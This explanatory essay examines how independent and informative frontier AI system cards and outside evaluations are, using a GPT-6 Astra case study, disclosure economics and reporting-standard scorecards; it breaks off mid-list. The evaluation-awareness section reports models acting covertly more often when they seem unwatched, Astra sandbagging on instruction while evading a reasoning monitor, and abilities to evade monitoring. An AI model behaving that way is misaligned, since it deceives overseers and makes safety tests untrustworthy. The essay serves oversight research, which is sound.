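# How independent and how informative are outside evaluations and system cards for frontier AI models?

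## Who tests frontier AI models and who writes the reports

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, test each new one for dangerous abilities and publish results when they release it. Outside organisations test many of the same models, usually by agreement with the developer and on terms the developer sets. Governments, customers and the public can repeat few of these tests, which often involve unreleased versions of a model and confidential material, so they depend on what the testers publish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, counts third-party evaluation among the key tools for making the industry more transparent. Readers' trust in the results should depend on who wrote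 them up, what the writers saw and what they were free to publish.

### The documents

A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a long one that covers how the model responds to harmful requests, how well it withstands jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass its safety training), whether it stays within limits on what it may do, and how capable it is in biology, hacking and AI research.

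A system card is based on the developer's safety framework, a policy stating which capabilities trigger which safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a paper from the developers' own industry body, describes a two-stage process. Staff first assess whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. If it has, they add safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, sets thresholds at two levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out a novel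 attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal.

A risk report is a developer's argued assessment of the risk from its models, sometimes published with passages removed. A system card can just list results, but a risk report must use them to support a conclusion. According to the Frontier Model Forum, reviewers of such arguments look for a specific safety claim, the evidence for it, the assumptions behind it, and the conditions under which it holds. For Astra, OpenAI wrote a related internal document, the Safeguards Report, which its leadership used in deciding that the safeguards were good enough for launch. OpenAI published a summary of the report in the system card.

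### What a dangerous-capability test consists of

Such a test has a task, an effort to bring out the model's best performance, a score, a threshold for that score, and a decision that follows. One of the biology tests in the Astra card has all five. The task is a set of 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, which specialists wrote for SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Each question describes a laboratory problem and offers several statements, and the model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones.

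Testers call the second step elicitation. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written by the British government's AI Security Institute in its first year of testing, lists the usual methods: better prompts, extra training on the subject, breaking the model's safeguards, and scaffolding, meaning software that gives the model tools and lets it work in steps. Nobody knows when elicitation has brought out everything a model can do, so OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound. Results can also overstate a model's ability. OpenAI suspected that Astra's 100% score on a hacking benchmark was inflated by old vulnerabilities the model had already seen. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published one, and used that to break in.

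Scoring a test requires judgment, such as whether to count a model's refusal to answer as a success. The 36 virologists who took SecureBio's test averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI set its indicative threshold at 31%, roughly the score of the 80th-percentile expert. Astra scored 55.78%, or 63.11% with refusals counted as successes, so it passed the threshold either way. On another test, of hands-on laboratory knowledge, the threshold was 80%, and Astra passed it only if refusals counted as successes, which raised its score from 63.33% to 90%. OpenAI chose to count them, the more cautious option, found that Astra was above the threshold on three of its four tests, and decided to treat the model as High in biology and chemistry.

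The developer also decides what score would count as dangerous. OpenAI used four tests to check for the Critical level in biology, and for three of them it wrote that setting a threshold "is difficult". It chose the numbers after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra fell short of all four thresholds. That is real evidence, but readers can't conclude much about danger from it unless they accept OpenAI's judgement about where danger begins.

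### Who does the testing

In first-party testing, the developer tests its own model. For example, OpenAI staff had Astra attack a hardened browser and supervised it without giving hints. Astra produced its first working exploit after 29 hours.

In contracted testing, outsiders supply labour or material for an assessment that the developer designs and interprets. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of biologists who tried scenarios on its models and scored how much the models helped. OpenAI then used those scores in its own assessment.

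In a third-party evaluation, an outside organisation tests the model using its own methods or reviews the developer's claims, and reaches its own conclusion. Sometimes only a review is practical. OpenAI tested how dangerous its open-weight model gpt-oss could become if someone retrained it to cause harm. It ran the experiments itself and asked outsiders to critique the method, because few of them had the infrastructure to repeat the work.

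These categories are hard to separate. OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors, so payment doesn't distinguish one category from another. SecureBio wrote questions that OpenAI runs in-house and also tests the models itself. Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, listed better terminology among the field's needs in its write-up of a workshop on third-party evaluation.

The field is small, a few dozen organisations worldwide by one estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The names that matter most here are these:

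- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit best known for estimating how long a task, measured in skilled human working time, a model can complete by itself.
- Apollo Research specialises in detecting deception by AI models. It states in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that it has worked with all the frontier developers on tests before release.
- Transluce is an AI research nonprofit. Its head of governance chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the industry group behind AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum operating conditions for evaluations.
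- SecureBio studies catastrophic biological risks and tests what models can do in biology.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is the British government's testing body.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is its American counterpart.
- Commercial evaluators include Irregular, which tests hacking ability, and Gray Swan, which attacks AI systems to find their weak points. Scale, a data and testing company, announced an agreement to evaluate models for the US institute under which developers choose whether the government sees the results.

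Britain and the United States also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), through which nine countries and the European Union work on common testing methods.

### From internal test to published card

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its route to publication passed through a series of choices, nearly all of them OpenAI's.

The company decided what to measure. It retired several tests that had become too easy for newer models and wrote or adopted replacements. It then rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. It delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened safeguards.

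It also decided which outside testers to invite. SecureBio tested the model on biology, and Irregular tested it on hacking. Gray Swan tested its resistance to prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file hijack the model. UK AISI examined whether people could still monitor the model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

SecureBio received pre-release versions with and without safeguards, including one trained to answer harmful requests, and OpenAI switched off its protective filters for the capability tests. Testing without safeguards matters because when a model refuses a question, testers learn little about whether it could have answered. OpenAI's general policy is to give evaluators versions it intends to be public or production-ready, and to provide deeper access when an evaluation needs it.

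Outside evaluators often have little time to test a model before its release. SecureBio's disclosure, as NPR reported it, shows that OpenAI agreed to five business days, that SecureBio cut the scope of its assessment, and that it then got four. The AEF-1 standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing nonprofit, told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) once estimated that light automated tests take a few days to run, that tests able to support meaningful conclusions take one to two weeks, and that the deepest tests take several weeks. Better tools may have shortened those times since, but four days still looks short. UK AISI also ran out of time with Astra. It could not finish its tests of the model acting as an agent, and said the limited time had reduced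 the depth of its analysis.

Developers decide what evaluators may see as well as how long they get. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, quotes METR's report on o3, an earlier OpenAI model, in which METR noted that it had "limited access to information about the model". For Astra, OpenAI showed its detailed scenarios of biological attack to selected third parties but not to the public, which is easy to defend on security grounds.

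Finally, OpenAI summarises outside tests in its system card, and some evaluators also publish their own reports. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 require evaluators to submit research for "review and approval in writing" before publishing it. They also treat the output of unreleased models, the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the contract as confidential. OpenAI says the review is for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The excerpts are illustrative and predate Astra by ten months, so a given evaluator may have negotiated better terms.

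OpenAI kept revising the card after its release. On 9 September it added caveats to the alignment section and removed a comparison chart it thought was confusing. On 22 September it corrected health scores from a misconfigured test. It logged each change at the top of the card.

### Five parts of independence

An evaluator's independence involves at least five separate questions, and the answers often differ for the same organisation.

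Some outside evaluators have financial ties to the developers whose models they test. OpenAI offers assessors payment or free use of its models. It says that no payment depends on the result and that some assessors decline compensation. SecureBio accepts funding to cover its costs in some engagements but not others, and says it will disclose which. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but acknowledges that free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Evaluators can also have other business with a developer. The consulting firm Accenture, which agreed in September 2026 to place evaluators inside Anthropic, already had a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its products to companies.

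An evaluator's independence depends partly on who picks it and who can drop it next time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An organisation whose work is testing unreleased models needs access from developers, so it has a reason not to displease them even if they don't pay it. Government institutes are in a better position, but they too have relied on developers' cooperation to test models before release.

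Access covers which version of a model an evaluator can test, how much time it has and what information it gets, as the Astra case showed. Access limits what an evaluator can find out more directly than any other part of independence, however honest the evaluator's staff are.

Developers' editorial control over outside reports ranges from a chance to correct factual errors to a contractual right to block or change the text. SecureBio says it controls the analysis and wording of its own reports, and that developers may flag confidential business information for removal before publication but have no authority to remove unfavourable findings.

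Ties between the staff of evaluators and AI companies are the hardest to avoid. METR has disclosed that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers.

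None of this settles how informative a report is. Informativeness means how far a statement should change a reader's belief, and it depends on how much likelier the statement is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an evaluator would write "we found no serious problem" about 90% of safe models and 80% of dangerous ones. A reader who started at even odds should move only to about 53% confidence that the model is safe. If the evaluator would write it about only 10% of dangerous models, the same words should take the reader to 90%. (The figures are invented; nobody has measured these rates for real evaluators.)

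A source that isn't independent can still be very informative. As Astra's developer, OpenAI is its least independent judge, yet OpenAI reports in its system card that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor. A company has little reason to publish that if it is false. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* thanks OpenAI for its commitment to testing and does not describe payment, testing time or review terms. But it makes specific claims that later work could contradict, reporting that Astra solved 86 of 226 realistic hacking challenges, compared with 34 for the previous model, and did not break into any fully hardened target.

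An independent evaluator may still not reach a clear answer. UK AISI, which is funded by the British government, found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. But it had not tested whether the model actually evades monitors, and it declined to make any claim about how monitorable Astra is overall. That was honest after a short test, but it leaves the question unanswered, partly because UK AISI had limited access.

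### When the model notices the test

Apollo Research defines evaluation awareness as a model's capability to tell testing from real use and adapt its behaviour accordingly. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, reports by testers inside or outside the company will overstate how well it behaves in real use.

There is experimental evidence that models act covertly less often when their reasoning mentions the possibility of a test. Apollo and OpenAI edited o3's written reasoning and measured how often the model then acted covertly. Deleting passages about possibly being tested raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Reading the reasoning only partly solves the problem, because a model's awareness of being tested may not appear there. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Claude Mythos Preview model and found signs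 of unstated awareness in 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.8% in which the model stated it.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor reading Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate failures, compared with nearly all of the previous model's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The experiment shows that Astra can sandbag when told to, but gives no evidence that it does so unprompted. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence against current models gaming their tasks for some long-term goal.

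The better checks involve editing a model's reasoning, reading its internal activity or suppressing its sense of being tested, all of which require access that only the developer can grant. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the same tools as the developer's own testers. Apollo would benefit from that arrangement, but the o3 result supports its case. Without those tools, an outsider could have measured how o3 behaved but could not have run the experiment that showed how much of the good behaviour depended on the model suspecting a test.

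## What economic theory says about biased reporting

Economists have long studied what readers can learn from a writer who knows more than they do and has a stake in what they conclude. Their usual examples are salesmen, company managers and advisers, but developers of frontier models are in a similar position. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for documenting how AI evaluations were done, starts from the premise that companies under evaluation have strong incentives to game audits and influence the reports. The theory shows how far such incentives reduce what readers can learn from a report. The rates in the examples below are illustrative.

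### How much a phrase is worth

The standard measure of informativeness is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a statement is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the reader's earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds that the claim is true.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has some dangerous capability, or odds of 1 to 4. Developers use a cautious phrase about 90% of the models that have the capability and 60% of those that lack it. The ratio of those rates is 1.5, which multiplies the odds to 1.5 to 4, so the reader's belief should rise only to 27%. If developers used the phrase about 90% of the models with the capability and 10% of those without it, the ratio would be 9 and the belief should rise to 69%. The wording is identical in both cases, so a reader needs to know which earlier models developers used the phrase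 about and whether those models had the capability.

A reader can learn more from the absence of a common phrase than from its presence. In the case where developers use the phrase for 60% of harmless models, they omit it for the other 40%, but for only 10% of capable models. A reader who notices that it is missing should lower the estimated probability that the model is capable from 20% to about 6%, a bigger change in the odds than seeing the phrase would justify.

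Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved that news about quality should be ranked by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the news if quality is better divided by its probability if quality is worse. One piece of news is more favourable than another to every reader who isn't already certain, whatever they believed before, only if its ratio is higher for every pair of a better and a worse quality. News is neutral if it is equally likely whatever the quality. For example, "cannot rule out" would be neutral if a developer put it in every system card regardless of the test results.

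Readers can multiply the likelihood ratios from several reports only if the reports are independent given the truth. Five or six independent reports with a ratio of 1.5 each would match one report with a ratio of 9. If a system card summarises an outside evaluation and the evaluator also publishes its own account of the same tests, the two together provide little more evidence than one report.

### Why silence should count as bad news

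A developer can also decline to publish anything about a test. According to a classic argument, this doesn't help the developer, because readers assume the worst. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the argument with a seller of apples in closed boxes. Each box has room for 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and can't lie about the number, but he can be vague. If he promises at least six apples, a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If he makes no promise, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty.

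Suppose that developers' models have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and readers at first assume that any developer who doesn't publish has the average score of 50. Every developer with a score above 50 then gains by publishing. The average among those that haven't published falls to 25, so developers with scores above 25 publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer with the lowest possible score has no reason to publish.

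Milgrom reached the same result with a salesman who can be as vague as he likes but can't make false statements. The salesman ends up revealing everything that matters to the buyer's decision. In Milgrom's example, a buyer who hears that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard may infer that it doesn't exceed it by much. By the same reasoning, a reader who is told that a model scored below a capability threshold, but not what it scored, should assume it scored just below.

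The argument depends on claims being easy for outsiders to check. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which a buyer can verify after the sale, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. Once a model is available to customers, its score on a public benchmark resembles the diamond's weight. A developer's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable is closer to the doctor's claim. Milgrom adds the stronger requirement that the buyer be able to verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know," which readers of system cards can rarely do.

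Unravelling also weakens when readers have limited attention. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's data, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable items. Suppose a developer runs ten safety tests on a model, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and reports the best three. Those three will average about 82, although the model's true average is 50. A reader who thinks there were only three tests will take 82 at face value, whereas knowing that there were ten would let them correct for the selection.

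### Why developers can still hide bad news

In practice, firms withhold a good deal of information. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) tries to explain why managers keep back even forecasts whose release wouldn't affect their firms' future earnings. One explanation, as described in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988), is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There Are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) makes the same point about sellers, saying that those with bad enough information imitate those who have none.

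The effect can be large. In the earlier example with safety scores from 0 to 100, if only half of developers have run the relevant test and readers don't know which half, developers with scores below about 41 will stay silent. The silent group also averages about 41, because it includes many developers who simply didn't test, so a developer with a score of 30 looks better by staying silent. If 90% of developers have run the test, the cut-off drops to 24. It reaches zero only if readers know that everyone has tested.

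Safety frameworks are therefore useful apart from the safeguards they require. If a developer has committed to testing every new model for biological and hacking abilities, readers know that results exist and can treat a failure to publish them as a bad sign. They can't do this with tests the developer never promised or outside evaluations that nobody announced.

Developers may also stay silent because publishing has drawbacks. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, traces this version of the theory to Verrecchia (1983). Suppose the drawbacks are equivalent to losing 10 points on the safety scale. Developers with scores below 20 then stay silent, because their average is 10 and a developer at exactly 20 who publishes is left with the same 10. Some of the drawbacks in AI are legitimate concerns, such as the risk of giving attackers a detailed plan, and others are commercial,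 such as revealing how a company trains its models. A silent developer may therefore have a bad result, or a moderately good one with serious drawbacks to publishing it. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) offers a theory of why managers release some information and withhold the rest.

Dye found in a 2017 paper that a seller who is liable to buyers for withheld information discloses less often as the damages rise or as detection becomes more likely. One plausible reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset when the seller has said nothing about it. If so, the result may not carry over to fines paid to the state, which don't compensate the people who relied on a system card.

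Grossman proposes warranties for cases where quality is too expensive to describe or verify. A lawyer who charges $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss shows confidence without explaining every past case. A developer could similarly accept liability for harm its model causes. But a warranty works only if both sides can observe the event that triggers it and the seller can pay, and the worst harms that evaluators test for could cost more than any developer owns.

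### What selective publication does to the record

Even a modest preference for publishing good news changes what readers should infer. Suppose that 20% of evaluations find something serious, and that the parties publish half of those but 95% of the rest. Out of 1,000 evaluations, the public then sees 100 of the 200 with serious findings and 760 of the 800 without. Only about 12% of published reports contain a serious finding, so anyone who relies on the published record alone will underestimate the true rate of 20%.

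The other 140 evaluations stay private, and 100 of them (71%) found something serious. A reader who knows an evaluation took place but sees no report should be very suspicious.

Readers often don't know whether a model was tested. Suppose that, besides the 1,000 tested models, there are another 1,000 that nobody tested, and that 200 of those have equally serious problems. The reader now sees 1,140 models without a report, of which 300 have a serious problem, so the probability that a model without a report has one is only 26%. METR's silent-exit option lets a developer leave an evaluation without anyone disclosing that it took part. Whatever other purposes the option serves, it makes the absence of a report less informative to readers.

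Hiding more findings makes readers only slightly more suspicious when no report appears. If the parties published only 10% of the serious findings instead of half, the proportion of published reports with a serious finding would fall from 12% to under 3%. But for readers who can't see which models evaluators tested, the probability that a model with no published report has a serious problem would rise only from 26% to 31%. Announcing every evaluation when it begins would help readers even if the contents stayed confidential. They would know which of the models without reports had been tested, and could apply the higher probability to those (71% in the original example and 82% in this one).

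### When readers can't check the claim

Many of the important statements in system cards are judgements, such as whether safeguards are adequate or how much risk remains. Economists analyse claims that nobody can check using the theory of cheap talk, in which the sender can lie without penalty. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a reader can learn from a sender whose interests differ somewhat from the reader's own.

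In the simplest case, a model's true safety is a number from 0 (least safe) to 1 (safest), with every value equally likely. Only the developer knows this number. The reader chooses a level of trust and wants it to match the model's true safety. The developer wants the reader's trust to exceed the true level by a fixed amount *b*, its bias. Each party's loss is proportional to the square of the distance between the reader's trust and the level that party wants.

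Precise, honest reporting can't last in this setting. If the reader believed exact statements, a developer with a model at 0.5 and a bias of 0.1 would report 0.6. The reader would learn to subtract 0.1, and the developer would then report 0.7. A small set of vague statements, each covering a range of the scale, can last because it leaves no way to exaggerate slightly. The developer must either use the honest statement or jump to the next one up, which would often produce more trust than even the developer wants.

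With two messages, "unsafe" and "safe", the split must fall at the point *t* where the developer is indifferent between them. A reader who hears "unsafe" assumes the midpoint of the lower range, *t*/2, and a reader who hears "safe" assumes the midpoint of the upper range, (1 + *t*)/2. A developer at *t* wants trust of *t* + *b*, so it is indifferent only if *t* + *b* is halfway between those midpoints, which gives *t* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

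With a bias of 0.1, the split is at 0.3. "Safe" covers the 70% of possible models above that point, and the reader responds to all of them with trust of 0.65. "Unsafe" covers only the other 30%, so the unfavourable message is more precise. With a bias of 0.25, the split falls to zero, so "safe" covers every model and conveys no information.

Smaller biases allow more messages. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, derives the general rule that each range must be longer than the one below it by 4*b*. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark for the honesty of language models as advisers, gives exact divisions for several biases. The table adds the results for biases of 0.10 and 0.25.

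| Sender's bias | Most messages possible | Where the scale splits | Share of states under the most favourable message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 26% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 49% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.01, 0.35 | 65% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 70% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 74% |
| 0.25 | 1 | none | 100% |

Even a bias of one hundredth of the scale leaves only seven usable statements, and the top one covers a quarter of all models. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the original proof that these divisions exist and confirms the theorem.

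Vague messages can still be useful. With a bias of 0.1, the two messages remove 63% of the reader's uncertainty, measured as variance. The bias also hurts the developer. Readers who understand the bias are right on average, so the developer can't raise their trust overall, and both sides lose when its messages become vaguer. Wolitzky shows that both sides in this case prefer the equilibrium that conveys more information.

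That equilibrium is the best case. There is always another in which readers ignore the messages and the developer has no reason to make them meaningful. However, Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017), in *Straight Talk*, found that longer exchanges allow better outcomes than a single message when the bias is between 0.125 and about 0.35, including at 0.25, where a single message conveys nothing. A system card is a single message to most readers, whereas a reviewer who can question the developer's staff for several weeks has something closer to a conversation.

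### How far the assumptions fit system cards

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most earlier theory into models where senders can withhold information but not lie, and models of cheap talk, where lying carries no direct penalty. System cards fall between the two because outsiders can rerun some tests on the released model, and a false statement could bring lawsuits, regulatory action or exposure by employees. Milgrom suggests that truth-in-advertising laws might justify assuming that a salesman doesn't lie. That assumption is reasonable for a specific score in a system card, but much weaker for a phrase like "adequate safeguards", which a court would struggle to call false. Legal risk therefore gives a developer with bad news a reason to write vaguely instead of lying.

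Crawford and Sobel assume that the sender knows the truth. Developers often don't, because elicitation can miss some of what a model can do. Vague language in a system card may therefore reflect honest uncertainty, and a reader who treats all of it as evasion will be too suspicious. It is better to ask for the underlying scores and how much elicitation was done, since a developer that is honestly uncertain can usually supply both.

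The cheap-talk results also assume that readers know the size of the sender's bias. A regulator may have a rough idea of it, but members of the public may have none, and those who underestimate it will trust the system card too much. The direction of the bias may also depend on the audience. A developer wants regulators to believe that a model is safe and customers to believe that it is powerful. Because both groups read the same document, the developer will find it harder to play down the model's abilities.

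Safety also isn't really a single number, which may help readers. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods, each equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, and a buyer who will take at most one. If the seller says which good is better, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The buyer can believe the comparison because the seller gains nothing by reversing it. Similarly, a developer's statement that its model is more dangerous in hacking than in biology could be more credible than its statement about how dangerous the model is overall. Wolitzky warns that it isn't clear how robust such results are when the seller slightly prefers one outcome. Developers probably do have such preferences, since a high rating in one field can require more expensive safeguards than a high rating in another.

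A developer also has some control over what evidence is produced. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) models a sender who chooses a test in advance and can't distort or conceal the result. The sender can still manipulate the decision through the choice of test. Suppose 20% of models have a dangerous capability and a regulator will accept any model with no more than a 10% chance of having it. The developer can choose a test that passes every harmless model and 44% of the dangerous ones. A model that passes then has just under a 10% chance of being dangerous, so the regulator accepts it. The developer gets 89% of its models approved, instead of the 80% that a perfect test would allow, even though every result it publishes is true. Weak elicitation or a generous threshold could have the same effect, so a reader needs to know how often the test would miss the capability, as well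 as whether the model passed.

A second informed sender can help the reader learn the truth. If a developer and an outside evaluator both know the truth and report separately, the reader can believe them when they agree and respond to disagreement in a way that neither wants, such as assuming the worst. In Wolitzky's simplest version of this setup, both then tell the truth. Its central assumption is that the reader has a response that every sender dislikes at least as much as any other, which he says isn't necessarily realistic. Outside evaluators also usually know less than the developer, and they may have their own reasons to agree with it.

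### What a blunt report costs an evaluator

Grossman assumed that the seller would never deal with the same buyer again, because he wanted to give the seller the strongest possible incentive to withhold information. A seller who hopes for repeat business has more reason to be honest. An evaluator who hopes for repeat business can have less reason to be honest, because the developer, not the reader, decides whether the evaluator gets access next time.

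Suppose an evaluator values each engagement with a developer at 1 unit, and counts each later engagement as worth 90% of the one before it. All future engagements together are then worth 9 units. If blunt wording raises the chance of losing them by 20 percentage points, the expected loss is 1.8 units. The evaluator will write bluntly only if it values the immediate benefit at more than that. If it expected a short relationship and counted each later engagement as worth 50% of the one before, the expected loss would fall to 0.2 units.

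Even evaluators who care only about safety may soften a minor criticism to keep the access they need to find more dangerous flaws in future models. They have less reason to soften a grave finding, because publishing it does more good. The theory therefore predicts the most softening for findings of middling severity, where the problem is real but doesn't seem worth losing access over.

Evaluators also have a reason not to soften their findings, because they could lose funding and influence if readers found out. If that loss were also worth 9 units, the risk of it would outweigh the expected loss from being blunt only if the chance of discovery were above 20%, and outsiders who can't see earlier drafts will seldom find out. An evaluator with several clients or secure funding has less to lose if one developer stops inviting it, unless other developers also stop inviting evaluators known for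 being blunt. These are predictions from incentives, not evidence of what evaluators do, although a field experiment with auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat has tested similar incentives.

If an evaluator withholds some warnings regardless of whether they are correct, the warnings it does issue are as informative as before, but the absence of a warning is less reassuring. Suppose an independent evaluator would issue a warning about 90% of dangerous models and 10% of the others. A reader who starts with a 20% estimate of the chance of danger should raise it to 69% after a warning and lower it to about 3% if there is none. Now suppose the evaluator depends on the developer and withholds half of its warnings, whether or not they are correct. A warning should still raise the reader's estimate to 69%, because warnings are still nine times as likely for dangerous models as for the others.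 But if there is no warning, the chance of danger is now 13%, more than four times as high as before.

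## Scoring published reports against reporting standards

A score on a dangerous-capability test means little to readers who don't know how hard the testers tried, how they marked the answers or what score would have worried them. Several groups of researchers have made checklists of the information readers need and marked published documents against them, item by item. Their results show which facts the documents usually include and which they leave out.

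### The terms behind an evaluation

The checklist in *Audit Cards* covers the widest range of facts. It has six kinds of context:

- Auditor identity: the evaluators' expertise, background and track record.
- Scope: what they tested, for what purpose, and what would make the findings out of date.
- Methodology: how they ran the test, and how a score relates to the ability in question.
- Resource access: which version of the model they had, whether its safeguards were on, and how much time, money and computing power they could use.
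- Process integrity: who selected the evaluators, who paid them and what conflicts of interest they had.
- Review mechanisms: who checked the work, and how readers can report errors.

A report should also justify its choices and state its assumptions and limitations. The researchers drew the list from 25 earlier papers and refined it through interviews with ten people who build, write up or study evaluations.

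For the first version, they scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, 13 from developers and seven from outside evaluators. On each item, a report got 2 points for a comprehensive account, 1 for a minimal account and 0 for none. The overall average was 0.86, but scores varied widely between items.

| Item | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| Scope | 1.25 |
| Methodology | 1.15 |
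| Justifications | 1.10 |
| Review mechanisms | 1.10 |
| Auditor identity | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Resource access | 0.35 |
| Process integrity | 0.15 |

The reports usually explained the test but seldom the terms on which the evaluators worked. Only seven of the 20 gave any information about access. Three gave some about integrity, but they mostly described the contracts of people who took the tests as a human comparison group. Twelve mentioned the evaluators' expertise, but only three mentioned their background. None stated what would make its findings out of date, such as further training of the model.

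All seven reports by outside evaluators (METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes) scored zero on integrity, although they averaged higher overall than the developers' documents (about 1.0 versus about 0.8). Readers could not tell from these reports whether the evaluator depended on the developer. The sample ends in February 2025, and some evaluators, including SecureBio, have since begun to disclose their terms.

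Governance documents at the time gave evaluators little reason to disclose their access or the integrity of their process. The researchers checked 21 of these documents, including laws, voluntary standards and company policies, for rules or recommendations on what evaluation reports should disclose. Eight covered the integrity of the process and two covered evaluators' access. None of the six company policies covered access.

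The interviews suggest why few readers complained. Interviewees said people in the field judge evaluators informally, by reputation and past work, so insiders may not need the missing facts. Policymakers do need them, but have little time and often read the reports only for the main points. The reports therefore mostly serve other evaluators, who can fill in some of the gaps from what they already know.

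### Reports on chemical and biological tests

STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological ability, asks for more detail about a narrower subject. Its first version has 28 items in six groups, some of which are alternatives that depend on whether people or software graded the answers. The groups are:

- Threat relevance: what danger the test bears on, what result would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and a sample question with its answer.
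- Construction and grading: how many questions there are, who wrote the marking criteria, and how well the graders agreed.
- Elicitation: which version of the model the testers used, with what safeguards, and how they tried to get its best performance.
- Model performance: the scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- Baseline: how human experts did on the same test, or why a human comparison wasn't feasible.
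- Interpretation: what the developer concluded, what evidence would have changed its mind, how long staff had to study the results before release, and whether they disagreed.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* For most of the tests, two of the researchers independently marked each item as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, but only one did the initial marking for Gemini. All three then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote where necessary. They also sent their marks to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections.

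Of the 23 items in the tally, 16 were at least partially satisfied by one or more of the three reports, and eight of those were fully satisfied by at least one. No single account of a test came close to that. The best account in the o3 report at least partially met 11 of 20 applicable items, the best in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. But each report included useful details that the others lacked, so the companies could improve their reports by copying one another.

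All three reports included some form of a virology test from SecureBio, but they reported the results unevenly. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its scores but omitted human experts' scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores but omitted confidence intervals. Without the human scores, readers could see that Gemini 2.5 Pro had improved on earlier Gemini models but not whether it had reached a worrying level. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Gemini's six results, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. This comparison is also imperfect because the virologists had taken a harder version of the virology test than the model did.

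None of the three reports met seven of the items. Reed and colleagues single out three:

- Sample questions: Anthropic, for example, described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons without showing one, so readers couldn't tell whether it tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.
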